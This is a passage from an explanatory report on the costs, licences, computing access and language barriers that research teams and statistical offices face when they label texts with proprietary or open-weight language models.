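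The agency also had help from researchers at the International Growth Centre and Oxford, who designed the procedure, wrote the program and analysed the errors. They planned to give the agency a version that works with an Excel file and needs no programming, which would matter more to most offices than a cheaper model.

### Who may reuse the labels?

A team can normally publish labels from a proprietary model, but it may not be allowed to train another model on them. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms gave customers ownership of the output but barred them from using it to develop competing models. The terms made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer did not distribute or sell them. Anthropic and Google also barred customers from using their services to train competing models.

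If Insee had relabelled its businesses with an OpenAI model, it could have trained its classifier on those labels and used it in-house. But the exception would not have covered sharing the classifier with other statistical offices, and Insee would have had to argue that a tool for coding businesses doesn't compete with OpenAI. That argument seems strong, but a public body may not want to depend on it.

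The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences place no such limits on output, but some developers' own licences have. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the output to improve any other large language model. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this but added the naming rule described earlier. A team that pays a hosting company for access to an open-weight model also has to check the host's terms.

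Terms change, so a team should save a copy of the terms that applied when it ran the model. These terms do not change who holds the rights to the texts.

### What researchers do with open weights

Researchers use open weights for many things that proprietary services do not allow. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024 for examples. Its report, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), compares 258 papers that needed access to a model's weights with 137 that used closed models.

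The second group almost only sent prompts and studied the answers. In the first group, 67% of papers fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internal workings and 27% compressed it to run on less hardware. About 8% continued a model's general training on large amounts of new text, for example to improve its Spanish or Chinese. Others merged models or measured how fast the models ran on different machines.

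This contrast results partly from the method. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, because a closed model can do that too. Ordinary labelling only involves prompting, so the study provides little evidence about whether labelling projects need open weights.

The sample also offers limited support for the idea that open weights spread research more evenly. Nearly 90% of the papers had an academic author, but 64% had an author at an American organisation and 38% had one at a Chinese organisation. The sample favours well-known papers in English, so it probably misses many smaller projects elsewhere.

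### Computing at universities

Most academic AI researchers have enough computing power to label texts, though far too little to build a leading model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of these researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. By the earlier estimate, two rented H100s can label a million short texts in about four hours, so four GPUs are plenty, even if they are older. Historians and sociologists, however, may have no GPUs.

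American researchers can apply for time on national machines. The main programme, ACCESS, approves small requests quickly and has served more than 2,000 institutions. But between 2014 and 2023, the country's most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of these machines' users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that staff who teach a lot and have little administrative support also have little time to apply for resources and manage grants.

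More computing helps some kinds of research more than others. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a study of work on large general-purpose models, found that greater computing power was associated with more papers and citations, but that some highly cited papers came from institutions with little of it. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) makes the same point about research on language processing. For someone producing a labelled dataset, an extra GPU soon stops helping, because checking the labels takes longer than running the model.

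### Payment and connections in poorer countries

The gaps are wider between countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

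Open weights do not automatically help these researchers. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes proprietary models as the more affordable and practical option for scholars in the global south, because these scholars cannot easily get suitable hardware and their universities cannot afford cloud services priced in foreign currency. In the Zambian case, too, the cheapest good option was proprietary.

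Even a small API bill can be hard to pay. Companies usually want a payment card that works internationally, which a researcher may not have and a public office may not be allowed to use. When prices are in dollars, the bill in local currency also rises by half if that currency loses a third of its value against the dollar. Open weights are free, but downloading a large model is slow and expensive on a poor connection.

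Paying for computing can also bring control over the results. Adan and colleagues studied twelve projects that tested AI systems in African settings. African researchers often contributed data, tasks and knowledge of local languages, while institutions abroad controlled the computing and the overall design. In a 2025 international test, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks and translated and labelled data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. A team labelling data can avoid this pattern by running a good enough model on one laptop and keeping control of the data, the method and the decision to publish.

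### Smaller languages

The same text takes more tokens in many smaller languages than in English, because developers chose the tokens to suit the languages they had the most text in. Users therefore pay more to process it, though with a cheap model the extra cost is small. If the 100,000 articles took three times as many tokens, with the instructions still in English, the bill for Claude Haiku 5.5 would rise from $32.50 to $58.50.

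Lower accuracy adds more to the cost than the extra tokens do. If a model makes twice as many errors in a smaller language, the earlier example requires 980 checks instead of 500. At the same rates, the extra checks cost $1,600, about sixty times the extra cost of the tokens. There may also be few trained coders who speak the language. Even when the text is in English, a model may lack knowledge of the country. In Zambia, some models chose the wrong code because they treated a job like its equivalent in a richer country.

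Open-weight models have a clear advantage here, because speakers of a language can train them further without waiting for the developer. Researchers did this for Spanish and Chinese, which have huge amounts of text and many specialists. It is much harder for a language with little digital text and few people who can do the training.

### Do open weights widen participation?

Open-weight models let organisations with some technical staff produce datasets from texts they cannot send to a company. Insee could relabel a million businesses on its own platform and can share the classifier it trained. AIML4OS lets smaller statistical offices use the same machines. A sociologist with confidential interviews and a good laptop also gains a great deal.

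For public texts, cheap APIs have probably done more than locally run models to let more people produce datasets. Using them requires no GPU and little technical skill, and the smallest proprietary models cost less than many hosted open-weight ones. Researchers who want to remain free to reuse the labels can pay by the token for a hosted open-weight model instead of running a server.

Hardware is less of an obstacle to producing datasets with AI than it was, but skills remain scarce. One laptop can handle many labelling jobs, and pooled machines can handle most of the rest. A shared platform can supply some of the scarce skills, such as running a server, but it cannot replace people who know what the labels should mean. Insee needed 25 experts in business classification, and Zambia needed senior staff who knew the country's labour market.

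Public programmes tend to focus on computing hardware. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, and recommends that development banks help pay for access. This would help teams that train models or handle confidential texts. For labelling, the same programmes should also pay for human coders and codebooks, because a team without coders can't check whether its labels are right, even if it has free GPUs. A team that has $1,700 for checks can usually find $33 for the model.
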